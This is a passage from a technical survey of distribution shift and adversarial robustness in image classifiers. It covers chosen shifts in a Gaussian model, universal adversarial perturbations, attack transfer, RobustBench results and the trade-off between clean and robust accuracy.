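The 90% model falls to 60%, lower than the 66% it would get as the target of the earlier shift, but the order of the models is unchanged and ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy perfectly. A large loss of accuracy is therefore not evidence that the trend has failed. If βc were larger than α, the slope would be negative and the best models on D would be the worst on D′, but the models would still be on a line.

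This kind of damage takes a much longer shift. With c = 0.03, the length that lowered the target's accuracy by 15 points, a shift against μ lowers a 90% model's accuracy by only half a point, because the model's weights have a cosine of only 0.04 with μ in this simulation. The weights mostly reflect chance patterns in the training sample, and the model's accuracy comes from the small part that agrees with the signal. A shift against μ has to be about 25 times as long as one against the model's own weights to lower its accuracy by 0.47 probits.

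Splitting Δ into a part along μ and a part perpendicular to it explains both cases. The part along μ changes each model's OOD accuracy, in probits, in proportion to its ID accuracy, so it alters only the slope. ID accuracy does not determine the effect of the perpendicular part. If that effect is the same for all the tested models, they move by the same number of probits and form a parallel line, but if it varies between models, the points scatter. A shift therefore breaks the line when it acts on something that distinguishes the models from one another. The shift aimed at θ* does this because it is almost entirely perpendicular to μ and matches one model's peculiarities.

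This also limits what a chooser can do to many models at once. Suppose 100 models have weights at right angles to one another, and the chooser divides a Δ of length 0.03 equally among them. Each model then moves by only 0.047 probits, a tenth of what a single target would lose and about as much as under a random Δ of length 1. If every pair of models has a cosine of 0.5 instead, the chooser can point Δ along the direction they share, and each model loses about 0.34 probits. In each case, all 100 models lose the same amount, so their points still form a line. To scatter the points, the chooser has to make some models lose more than others.

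Tramèr and colleagues carried out a real-data version of the attack on the shared signal, again with 3s and 7s. They moved each image a fixed distance along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, towards the wrong class. The correct digit remained obvious to the eye, though some images acquired a faint ghost of the other one. They did not consult any model to choose this direction, but all four models lost accuracy:

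| Model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All the linear and quadratic models found to have weights that did not align with the difference between the class averages were inaccurate to begin with. On this task, an accurate model of either type must rely on the direction under attack. The same method worked on Android malware, where changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features lowered a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

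As in the Gaussian model, the shift lowered every model's accuracy, and the least and most accurate models kept their places. But four models are too few to establish a line, and the two that started at 99.3% finished eight points apart. Networks transform their inputs before the last layer classifies them, so a shift along the difference between the class averages may not keep that direction inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues found that the convolutional network, which held up best, preserved the direction too poorly for their theoretical guarantee to apply.

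Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether the linear trend accompanies shifts that change only the scale of a network's features. They restated the theory more generally. If a shift changes the size of the class means but not their direction, and the size of the noise but not its shape, all linear classifiers lie on a line of slope α/γ. They then measured the features passed to a network's last layer, which is itself a linear classifier. Between CIFAR-10 and a noisy version of it on which the usual trend is weak, the class means of these features had an average cosine of 0.69, so the shift had changed their direction considerably.

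Kim and colleagues next applied test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model using unlabelled data from the test distribution. With one such method, TENT, the cosine rose to 0.99 and the adapted models' accuracies fell close to a line. The line's slope was 0.78, compared with the 0.75 predicted from the changes in feature size. They do not claim to fully explain why adaptation has this effect. But the models were adapted using data from D′ and so are no longer independent of the shift, which means independence cannot be necessary for a line. It is enough for the shift to change only the scale of the features that reach the final classifier.

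### How far the argument reaches

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the targeted shift with linear classifiers, Gaussian data and a single simulation. The single simulation is the least important of these limits, because the equation gives the exact result for linear classifiers. It is harder to tell whether anything similar happens with nonlinear models.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a closely parallel result for the kind of network that Tripuraneni and colleagues studied, which has a random first layer and outputs a single number. When the network and the training set are very large, two networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable errors on D, but the functions they learn are, in a precise sense, nearly as close to perpendicular as they can be.

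D'Amour and colleagues then used one network's random weights to choose a small displacement of the inputs. It roughly tripled that network's average squared error and left the other network's almost unchanged. They derived this result mathematically and ran simulations with 80-dimensional inputs. The Gaussian model predicts the same pattern for two classifiers with a cosine near 0. The two networks differed only in a random draw made before training.

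The Gaussian construction also assumes that the shift can depend on the labels, which is necessary to do the full damage to a classifier. Because the two class centres are at μ′ and −μ′, adding βΔ to μ′ moves the classes in opposite directions, each towards the target's wrong answer. If the chooser could only move all inputs the same way, by the same 0.47 standard deviations, the target would lose accuracy on one class but gain some on the other, and its overall accuracy would be 79% instead of 66%. D'Amour and colleagues did move all inputs the same way, but their networks predict numbers, so an error in either direction counts against them.

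The argument also does not show that a harmful direction corresponds to any change that could plausibly occur in real data. A person can add fog to a photograph or collect new ones from another country, but may have no practical way to move ten thousand photographs a short distance against one network's weights. The mechanism does not require intent, though. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives three conditions that together suffice to break the trend, one of which is a negative alignment between the learned weights and the average shift. Someone choosing a shift can create this alignment on purpose, but the formula Δ = c × θ*/‖θ*‖ requires the direction of the target's weight vector, which an outsider will often not have.

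## How much the chooser of the shift has to know

Someone without the target model's weights may still be able to run the model, or may have access to similar models. The Gaussian model shows how much damage a shift chosen with such partial knowledge can do. The calculations below keep the simulation's settings of 100,000 dimensions and a typical random deviation of 0.05 probits. The example is again a model with 90% ID accuracy, for which the line predicts 81.5% OOD accuracy.

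### Trying many shifts and keeping the worst

The least informed chooser needs only test scores. It draws N random directions of length 1, measures the target's accuracy under each and keeps the worst. In 100,000 dimensions the deviations follow a bell curve almost exactly, so the expected loss is the expected minimum of N draws from that curve.

| Random directions tried | Expected loss in probits | OOD accuracy under the worst one |
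|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 74% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.30 | 72% |

The loss grows roughly with the square root of log N, so extra tries soon add very little. Doubling the loss that 1,000 tries produce takes more than ten billion tries. Matching the targeted shift with c = −0.03 by chance would take close to 10²¹ tries, more than the 10¹⁹ implied by the tail bound that Miller and colleagues use.

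Benchmark makers can do a mild version of this without meaning to, if they run a model on several candidate datasets and publish the one with the lowest score. In the Gaussian model, choosing among a few dozen whole datasets in this way costs the model only two or three points. (Choosing individual test examples by a model's errors is a different and stronger method.)

These small losses depend on the data being able to move independently in 100,000 directions. A photograph may contain that many pixel values, but neighbouring pixels tend to change together, and weather, lighting and cameras alter images in far fewer independent ways. If the simulation had 1,000 dimensions but was otherwise the same, about one random direction in six would have a cosine of −0.03 or lower with the target, and the worst of 1,000 directions would leave the 90% model only 24% accurate. Selection by trial may therefore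 do much more harm on real data than in the table.

The worst of 1,000 random shifts moves a model about 3.2 times as far as a typical one, whether the typical deviation is 0.05 probits or 0.5. This ratio hardly depends on the dimension. Someone who knows how widely ordinary shifts of a certain kind scatter models around the line can use it to roughly estimate the effect of selecting among them.

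### Controlling a few of the dimensions

A chooser may instead know the model well but control only part of the data. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analyse this case under the name of semi-random noise. They draw a random subspace of m dimensions out of d, then look for the smallest change within that subspace that alters the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier, they prove that this change is longer than the smallest unrestricted one by a factor close to

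√(d/m).

The proof uses the same geometry as Theorem 1. The squared coordinates of a unit weight vector in d dimensions average 1/d, so its projection onto a random m-dimensional subspace has length about √(m/d). That length is the largest cosine with the weight vector that the chooser can achieve using a shift confined to the subspace.

For a shift of length 1 against the 90% model, partial control gives these results:

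| Dimensions controlled | Cosine with the target | Loss in probits | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 77% |
| 90 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 25% |

Someone who controls ten dimensions of the shift can do as much damage as someone who gets 1,000 blind tries. Controlling 90 dimensions, fewer than one in a thousand, does as much damage as the targeted shift with c = −0.03. But a shift restricted to 90 dimensions needs a length of 1, about 33 times the 0.03 needed with full control, and such a large movement in so few dimensions would be easy to notice.

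The chooser does not have to see the target's weights. Under a shift along a single dimension, the target's distance from the line, in probits, is proportional to its weight in that dimension. The chooser can therefore find all 90 weights by testing each dimension once, and then combine the dimensions into one shift that puts the target 0.47 probits below the line. Using only the most damaging of the 90 directions would put it 0.12 probits below. About 10¹⁹ blind tests would not be enough to find a shift as damaging as the combined one. Each of the 90 tests typically changes accuracy by only about 1.3 points, so the chooser needs thousands of labelled examples per test to measure the effect well.

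Knowing which coordinates matter also helps the chooser. Suppose again that the target uses 3,000 of the 100,000 coordinates, with weights of equal size. The chooser can then reach a cosine of 0.03 by controlling only three of those 3,000.

Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat. They tested it on four image networks by searching subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the image's dimensions. The average length of the smallest harmful change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. Another subspace consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, and had 1/228 as many dimensions as the image. Adding a mixture of these words too faint to see changed a network's answer.

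In their experiments, however, each image gets its own change. Unlike a linear classifier's, a network's most harmful direction can differ from image to image, so the experiments do not show that a single shift could harm a network on most of its inputs.

### Knowing a whole pool of models

Now suppose the chooser knows the weights of k linear classifiers and wants to set how far each one lands from the line. Each chosen distance fixes the inner product between Δ and one model's unit weight vector, which gives k linear equations in the d coordinates of Δ. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the equations always have a solution. The chooser can then produce any pattern of deviations, as long as Δ is allowed to be long enough.

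The required length depends on how similar the models are. Let t be the list of desired inner products and G the table of cosines between the models. The shortest suitable Δ has length

√(tᵀG⁻¹t).

The next table is for two models that both have 90% ID accuracy. It compares the length of Δ needed for three outcomes when the models' weights have a cosine of 0.9 and when they are at right angles.

| OOD accuracy of the first model | OOD accuracy of the second model | Length of Δ at cosine 0.9 | Length of Δ at cosine 0 |
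|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 66% | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 66% | 81.5% | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| 66% | 91% | 0.134 | 0.042 |

Lowering the accuracy of one of two similar models while raising the other's takes a Δ more than four times as long as lowering both, because Δ must follow the small difference between their weights. The required length, 0.134, is still far below the limit of 1, so the chooser could leave two very similar models 25 points apart. The limit prevents this only when the models are almost identical. At a cosine of 0.999, for example, Δ would need a length of 1.34.

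A linear trend doesn't prove that a shift wasn't chosen adversarially. Within the limit on length, a chooser who knows the whole pool of models could place the points on a straight line with any slope, including one where models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

A more realistic chooser knows a pool of models but not the target. Suppose all the models, including the target, have pairwise cosines of 0.25. A shift of length 0.03 aimed at one known model lowers the unseen target's accuracy by 0.12 probits. If the chooser aims at the average of ten known models, the drop is 0.21, and with a hundred models it is 0.23. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each known model and keeps what they share with each other and the target. The drop can never exceed 0.24 here, however large the pool, because the rest of the target's weights is unique to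 it.

### One vector for every image

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a single fixed vector, added to every image, could change a real network's answer on most of them. Adding the vector shifts the whole distribution, as in the Gaussian model, except that every class moves in the same direction.

Their algorithm starts from a vector of zeros and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the vector fails to change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would change it, adds it to the vector and shrinks the result if it exceeds a size limit. It repeats this until the vector changes the network's answer on a large enough share of the images. In the main experiment, the vector could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is barely visible.

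With 10,000 training images, the resulting vectors changed between 78% and 94% of six networks' answers on 50,000 new ImageNet images. This share is called the fooling rate. It is not quite a loss of accuracy, since it also counts images that the network had labelled wrongly before. The researchers then added each network's vector to images shown to the other five:

| Network used to build the vector | Fooling rate on that network | Lowest rate on another network | Highest rate on another network |
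|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 42% | 72% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93% | 40% | 74% (VGG-F) |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 39% | 46% (VGG-F) |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 56% | 73% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54% | 74% (VGG-16) |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 46% | 51% (GoogLeNet) |

The chooser needs little data. A vector built from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions on new images. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports a different method that built vectors from 64 images and changed more than 40% of predictions on every network tested. A vector built for one network sometimes changed more of another network's predictions than that network's own vector did, so these methods evidently don't find the most harmful vector.

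The chooser also doesn't need access to the model's internals. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) builds universal perturbation vectors using only the label a network returns for each image, and reports fooling rates above 30% on networks other than the one it queried.

Moving both classes in the same direction did little harm in the Gaussian model, but using one direction for every class limits the harm much less when there are 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adding their vectors to images makes the classifier give most of them one of a few dominant labels, which are wrong for almost every image.

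A closer analogue of the Gaussian shift uses a separate vector for each class. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports fooling rates of 34% to 51% for this approach on ImageNet networks, compared with 8% to 10% for a random perturbation. The class-wise rates are lower than those for a single common vector, even though a separate vector for each class gives the chooser more freedom. The method's approximations are a likely reason, since they reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 52%.

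Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about effective dimensions. They tested CaffeNet with vectors of equal length, about 4% of the length of an average image. A random vector changed 10% of the answers, and the universal vector changed 85%. To explain the difference, they found the smallest change that altered CaffeNet's answer for each of many images, then extracted the 100 directions that best summarise these changes. A random combination of those directions changed 38% of the answers on new images.

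This network is thus sensitive mainly to directions in a small part of a space with roughly 150,000 dimensions. Someone who tried random shifts inside that part would do far better than the table of blind tries predicts. Finding that part required using the network, but natural variation, such as a change of camera, could overlap with it by chance.

A network can also have many harmful directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built five vectors for GoogLeNet by changing only the order of the training images, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Training VGG-F further on images with such vectors added helped only a little. A newly computed vector still changed 76% of the network's predictions, down from 94%, and a second round of training brought no further improvement.

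### What transfer depends on

Transfer is the effect of an attack on a model other than the one used to build it. In the Gaussian model, transfer depends entirely on the cosine between the two models' weights. No single number determines transfer between networks, but recent measurements show that it depends heavily on how the models are related.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) altered 2,000 ImageNet images to mislead each of eight small networks and then tested larger networks on the altered images. The attacks transferred strongly within a family, such as from a small DenseNet or vision transformer to a larger one. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also concludes that transfer depends on the pair of models rather than on either model alone. A shared backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more for one attack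 method, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. Two detectors can therefore be similar under one attack and less similar under another, which is impossible for linear classifiers with a fixed cosine.

General measures of network similarity predict less reliably whether an attack will transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared the internal activations of many convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment. The scores averaged 0.45 and ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, while the success of transferred attacks varied widely for some methods. A regression model predicted the success rate with over 90% accuracy for certain attacks, but the results changed between subsets of the data.

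*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Katzir and Elovici that attackers can almost never tell reliably whether a particular altered image will fool an unseen model. A chooser of shifts needs to predict only the average effect over many images, which is easier. Attackers can also aim for broad transfer from the start. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents a single perturbation designed to work across images, datasets, tasks and versions of CLIP.

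### When transfer preserves the line

Whether a transferred attack breaks the line depends on how evenly it affects the models. Suppose the chooser aims the shift with c = −0.03 at one model, and the others all have 90% ID accuracy. If their cosines with the target lie between 0.85 and 0.95, their OOD accuracies fall to between 67% and 69%, close to the target's 66%. If the cosines lie between 0.1 and 0.6, the accuracies range from 73% to 80%. When transfer is strong, most cosines are near their maximum of 1 and cannot differ much, so all the models lose similar amounts of accuracy. Weaker transfer allows the cosines to vary more, so some models lose much more accuracy than others and the points scatter.

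A vector that transfers weakly can still affect other networks about equally. The one built for ResNet-152 changed between 46% and 51% of the predictions of each of the other five networks, while the one built for VGG-16 changed more, but less evenly, at 56% to 73%. The ResNet-152 vector would therefore separate ResNet-152 from the other five without separating those five much from each other. Fooling rates on six networks are too little evidence to say what would happen to a fitted line.

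Awad and colleagues provide a clearer case of uneven transfer. Half of their networks had standard training and half had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model being trained. Each set of altered test images was the same for every network tested on it, so it acted as one shifted test set chosen with knowledge of a different model. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks under test.

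| Networks used to build the attack | Accuracy of standard networks | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained | 27% | 13% |

Both rows show the same networks, with the same ID accuracy. The adversarially trained networks are 15 points ahead of the standard ones when the attack comes from standard networks, but 13 points behind when it comes from adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on the same visible parts of objects, so an attack on one harms the others, but their evidence is mainly images of which pixels influenced a few networks. The attack also changed pixel values by up to 16 units, while the training had used changes of up to 2. No line based on ID accuracy could predict both rows, because the order of the two groups depends on which models the chooser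 had.

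## When every model faces its own worst shift: adversarial robustness

Awad and colleagues tested many networks on the same altered images, but most research on adversarial attacks alters the images separately for each model. A model then can't avoid the attack by being unlike the target, because the images are altered to fool that specific model.

An adversarial example must keep its correct label despite the alteration that makes the model err. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right whatever anyone does to them within a stated limit:

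rob(f) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every allowed change δ, when the pair (x, y) comes from D.

Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on unaltered inputs, known as clean accuracy, because the allowed changes include leaving an input alone. Clean accuracy is the same as ID accuracy here.

The limit consists of a number ε and a norm, which measures the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates (three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels), each between 0 and 1. The usual limits are ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, for ℓ∞. Under the ℓ∞ limit, all 3,072 values can change by 0.031 at once, which gives δ an ℓ2 length of 1.74. This is more than three times the ℓ2 limit, under which a single value could still change by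 0.5.

### Why an attack on a linear classifier is a shift of the class means

In the Gaussian model, a linear classifier with weights θ labels an altered input correctly when

yθᵀ(x + δ) = yθᵀx + yθᵀδ

is positive. The first term on the right does not contain δ, and the second does not contain x. The attacker therefore only has to make yθᵀδ as negative as possible, and the best way to do this depends on the weights and the label but not on the individual input:

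- Under an ℓ2 limit, the best change is δ = −yε × θ/‖θ‖₂, which lowers the sum by ε‖θ‖₂.
- Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best change is δ = −yε × sign(θ), which moves every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Attacking every input separately therefore only moves the two class means in opposite directions. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* contains the same step for perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. Its main result on the Gaussian model also needs only one perturbation per class, so it also applies to an adversary who can move the class means but cannot change individual inputs.

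Dividing each loss by the noise strength σ‖θ‖₂ gives robust accuracy in probits:

ℓ2 limit: Φ⁻¹(rob(θ)) = Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) − ε/σ

ℓ∞ limit: Φ⁻¹(rob(θ)) = Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) − (ε/σ) × ‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖₂

### A parallel line under one norm and scatter under the other

In the ℓ2 formula, every linear classifier loses ε/σ probits, whatever its θ, so the points form a line parallel to the diagonal. If ε/σ is 0.5, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy has 63% robust accuracy, and one with 95% has 87%. If every classifier in the earlier simulation had faced its own shift of the same length as the target's, each would have lost the same 0.47 probits, and the line would just have been lower.

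This result relies on the noise being equally strong in every direction. If the noise has a covariance matrix Σ instead of σ²I, the loss becomes ε‖θ‖₂/√(θᵀΣθ), which varies between classifiers. A classifier that uses only directions where the noise has a tenth of the usual standard deviation loses ten times as many probits as one that uses only directions with the usual noise. Photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, so we should not expect ℓ2 attacks to produce a parallel line outside this simple model.

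Under the ℓ∞ limit, classifiers can differ in robustness even when the noise is equally strong in every direction. The ratio ‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖₂ is 1 for a classifier that uses a single coordinate and √k for one that uses k coordinates with weights of equal size. The next table compares classifiers with 90% clean accuracy at ε/σ = 0.01.

| Number of equal weights | ‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖₂ | Loss in probits | Robust accuracy |
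|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.32 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 3.16 | 3% |

On a scatter plot, these five points would form a vertical column.

The comparison is meaningful because such classifiers can have the same clean accuracy on the same data. Suppose the classifiers with 100 and 10,000 weights use separate coordinates, and μ has entries of 0.128σ in the first group and 0.0128σ in the second. The ratio θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖₂) is then 100 × 0.128/10 = 1.28 for the first classifier and 10,000 × 0.0128/100 = 1.28 for the second, so both have 90% accuracy. The attack takes 0.01σ from every entry, which is 8% of the signal in each of the 100 strong coordinates and 78% in each of the 10,000 weak ones.

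Clean accuracy measures only the total signal relative to the noise, not whether a classifier gathers that signal from a few strong coordinates or from many weak ones. Robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit depends on this difference.

### Attacking deep networks and training against attacks

For a deep network, the most harmful change differs from image to image and no formula gives it, so researchers search for it. The most common method, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

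1. Start from a random point within the limit around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any coordinate has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 10 to 20 times.

With a linear classifier, every step would point in the same direction, and the search would end at the ℓ∞ solution above. The search can miss a harmful change when the model is a neural network, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

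Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. Instead of the average loss on the training examples, it minimises the average of the worst loss within the limit:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The attacks therefore change as the network trains.

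In 2018, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* reported about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but only 47% on CIFAR-10 test images, which was then the best published figure for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean test accuracy of about 87%. It fitted almost the whole training set even under attack, so its robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images.

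### Equal clean accuracy, unequal robust accuracy

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It accepts only models that give the same output each time for a given input and supply usable gradients, since defences without these properties often hinder the search for an attack more than they improve the network. If someone finds a better attack on a listed model, the benchmark also records the lower accuracy.

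If clean accuracy predicted robust accuracy, models with the same clean accuracy would have similar robust accuracy. The table shows five pairs of CIFAR-10 models. The first three pairs come from the current RobustBench list, and the other two from the edition published around the end of 2020.

| Limit | Clean accuracy of the two models | Robust accuracy of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% and 93.69% | 73.71% and 63.89% |
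| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.50% and 87.50% | 63.38% and 56.29% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.30% and 87.20% | 62.79% and 44.83% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 91.10% and 91.03% | 65.87% and 0.00% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.74% and 94.78% | 80.53% and 0.00% |

Both models in the second row are WideResNet-28-10 networks, so the difference comes from how their developers trained them. A third network of this design, the second model in the last row, had ordinary training and has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under either limit. The model with 91.03% clean accuracy was a proposed defence that failed completely under AutoAttack.

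The last row also shows that little of the ℓ2 result for linear classifiers applies to networks. Two models with almost the same clean accuracy differ by 81 points under an ℓ2 attack, although the formula predicts the same drop in accuracy for both. A network's drop depends on how steeply its outputs change near each image compared with how confidently it classifies the image. Adversarial training evidently changes this relationship, whereas ε/σ is fixed for a linear classifier on round Gaussian clouds.

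Progress at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard has been slow since 2024. In the spring of 2026, a 2024 network was still in first place, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. *MeanSparse* (2024) claimed a record robust accuracy of 75.28% after adding a component to this network that suppresses small variations in its features. An attack that works around the component has since reduced that figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

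### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The most informative comparison is with ordinary models of the same architecture, or of a closely related one where no figure was available. The gaps in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
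|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 |

The best model exceeds its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit and by the same amount on ImageNet. No model exceeds its counterpart on the other two benchmarks. These gaps are approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from papers and software libraries with different training recipes, and about half of the counterparts have a related architecture rather than the same one. But the average gap has the same sign on all four benchmarks.

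The gap reflects how much accuracy models lose with present methods, which may be more than robustness inherently requires. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues for the view that the trade-off is inherent, and a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues for the view that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy.

In the Gaussian model, whether accuracy trades off against robustness depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 limit with round clouds there is no trade-off, because all linear classifiers lose the same number of probits, so the most accurate one is also the most robust. Under an ℓ∞ limit there can be a trade-off. The next table compares four linear classifiers using the class means from the example above, with 100 strong coordinates and 10,000 weak ones, and ε/σ again set to 0.01.

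| Coordinates the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The weak ones, equal weights | 90% | 61% |
| The strong ones, equal weights | 90% | 88% |
| Both, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 96.5% | 85% |
| Both, weighted for the best robust accuracy | 94% | 89% |

The best weights for clean accuracy are proportional to the entries of μ, so a weak coordinate gets a tenth of the weight of a strong one. The best weights for robust accuracy are proportional to each entry minus the 0.01σ that the attack removes, so a weak coordinate gets only about a fortieth of the weight of a strong one. No choice of weights maximizes both accuracies. Moving from the third classifier to the fourth raises robust accuracy by four points and lowers clean accuracy by two to three.

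But the first two rows differ by 27 points in robust accuracy, with no loss of clean accuracy. A trade-off only constrains models that are about as good as the data allow, and most real models may be far from that limit. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, Bunzel finds that the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, six points above the average for all 98. Better training has evidently improved both accuracies. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 63% in 2019 to 77% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91%.

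MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has a robust accuracy of 69.71% and a clean accuracy of 95.19%, which is higher than the 94.78% of the ordinary network in Croce and colleagues' list. Its components are much larger than that network, so this comparison does not show that a model can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy.

A shortage of training data can also look like a trade-off. The four classifiers in the table are built from the exact class means, which a real learner must estimate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* analyzes a Gaussian model in which μ has length √d and the noise grows no faster than d^(1/4). It proves that a single training example is enough, with high probability, for 99% clean accuracy. But at the top of that noise range and with ε fixed, any learning method needs a number of examples that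 grows roughly as √d to do much better than 50% robust accuracy on average. With fewer examples, one change per class can cancel everything the examples reveal about the means, and the same change works against every learning method.

The same paper has a second model in which clean accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Each coordinate of an input is either 1 or −1, and an attacker can change it by less than 1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value removes any such change, and it loses no accuracy because rounding does not alter clean inputs. MNIST digits are mostly pure black or white, which may be why robust accuracy on them was so high in 2018. In the paper's experiments, adding a similar thresholding layer to networks helped on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

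People easily recognise most of the altered images, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on photographs must be possible in principle. The theoretical results showing a trade-off between the two apply to particular data distributions or families of classifiers, and no one has shown that they apply to all networks on real photographs.

### Robust accuracy before and after an ordinary shift

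Robust accuracy can be measured on both D and D′. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *OODRobustBench* for 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest. Their shifted datasets include CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, a set of artistic renditions, and 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, blur and noise. They attacked each model separately on every dataset and recorded its robust accuracy.

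They also tested a different kind of change, in which the images stay the same but the attack is of a type not used in training. The table gives their fitted lines for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, where r is a model's robust accuracy on the original images under the attack type used in training. All figures are in percentages rather than probits.

| What changes | Fitted line | R² | Prediction for r = 70% |
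|---|---|---|---|
| Images from other sources | 0.64r − 6.3 | 0.99 | 38.5% |
| Images with corruptions | 0.79r − 4.2 | 0.98 | 51% |
| Attack with a larger ε or another ℓp norm | 0.66r + 13.1 | 0.98 | 59% |
| Attack that changes colours, shapes or perceptual features | 0.37r + 0.7 | 0.62 | 27% |

The first three lines are about as straight as those that Miller and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy. In RobustBench, by contrast, robust accuracy varied widely between models with the same clean accuracy. The two results are compatible because the horizontal axes measure different things. In RobustBench, the axes differ by an attack, which affects each model differently. In the first two rows here, both axes measure each model's accuracy under its own attack, and they differ by a change of images that is the same for every model and was chosen without regard to any of them.

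The Gaussian model shows how this can restore a line. Suppose that D′ moves the class means and changes the noise as in Theorem 1, and that each classifier faces its worst ℓ∞ change under both D and D′. Combining the earlier formulas gives

Φ⁻¹(rob_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(rob_D(θ)) − ((1 − α)/γ) × (ε/σ) × ‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖₂ + (β/γσ) × (θ/‖θ‖₂)ᵀΔ.

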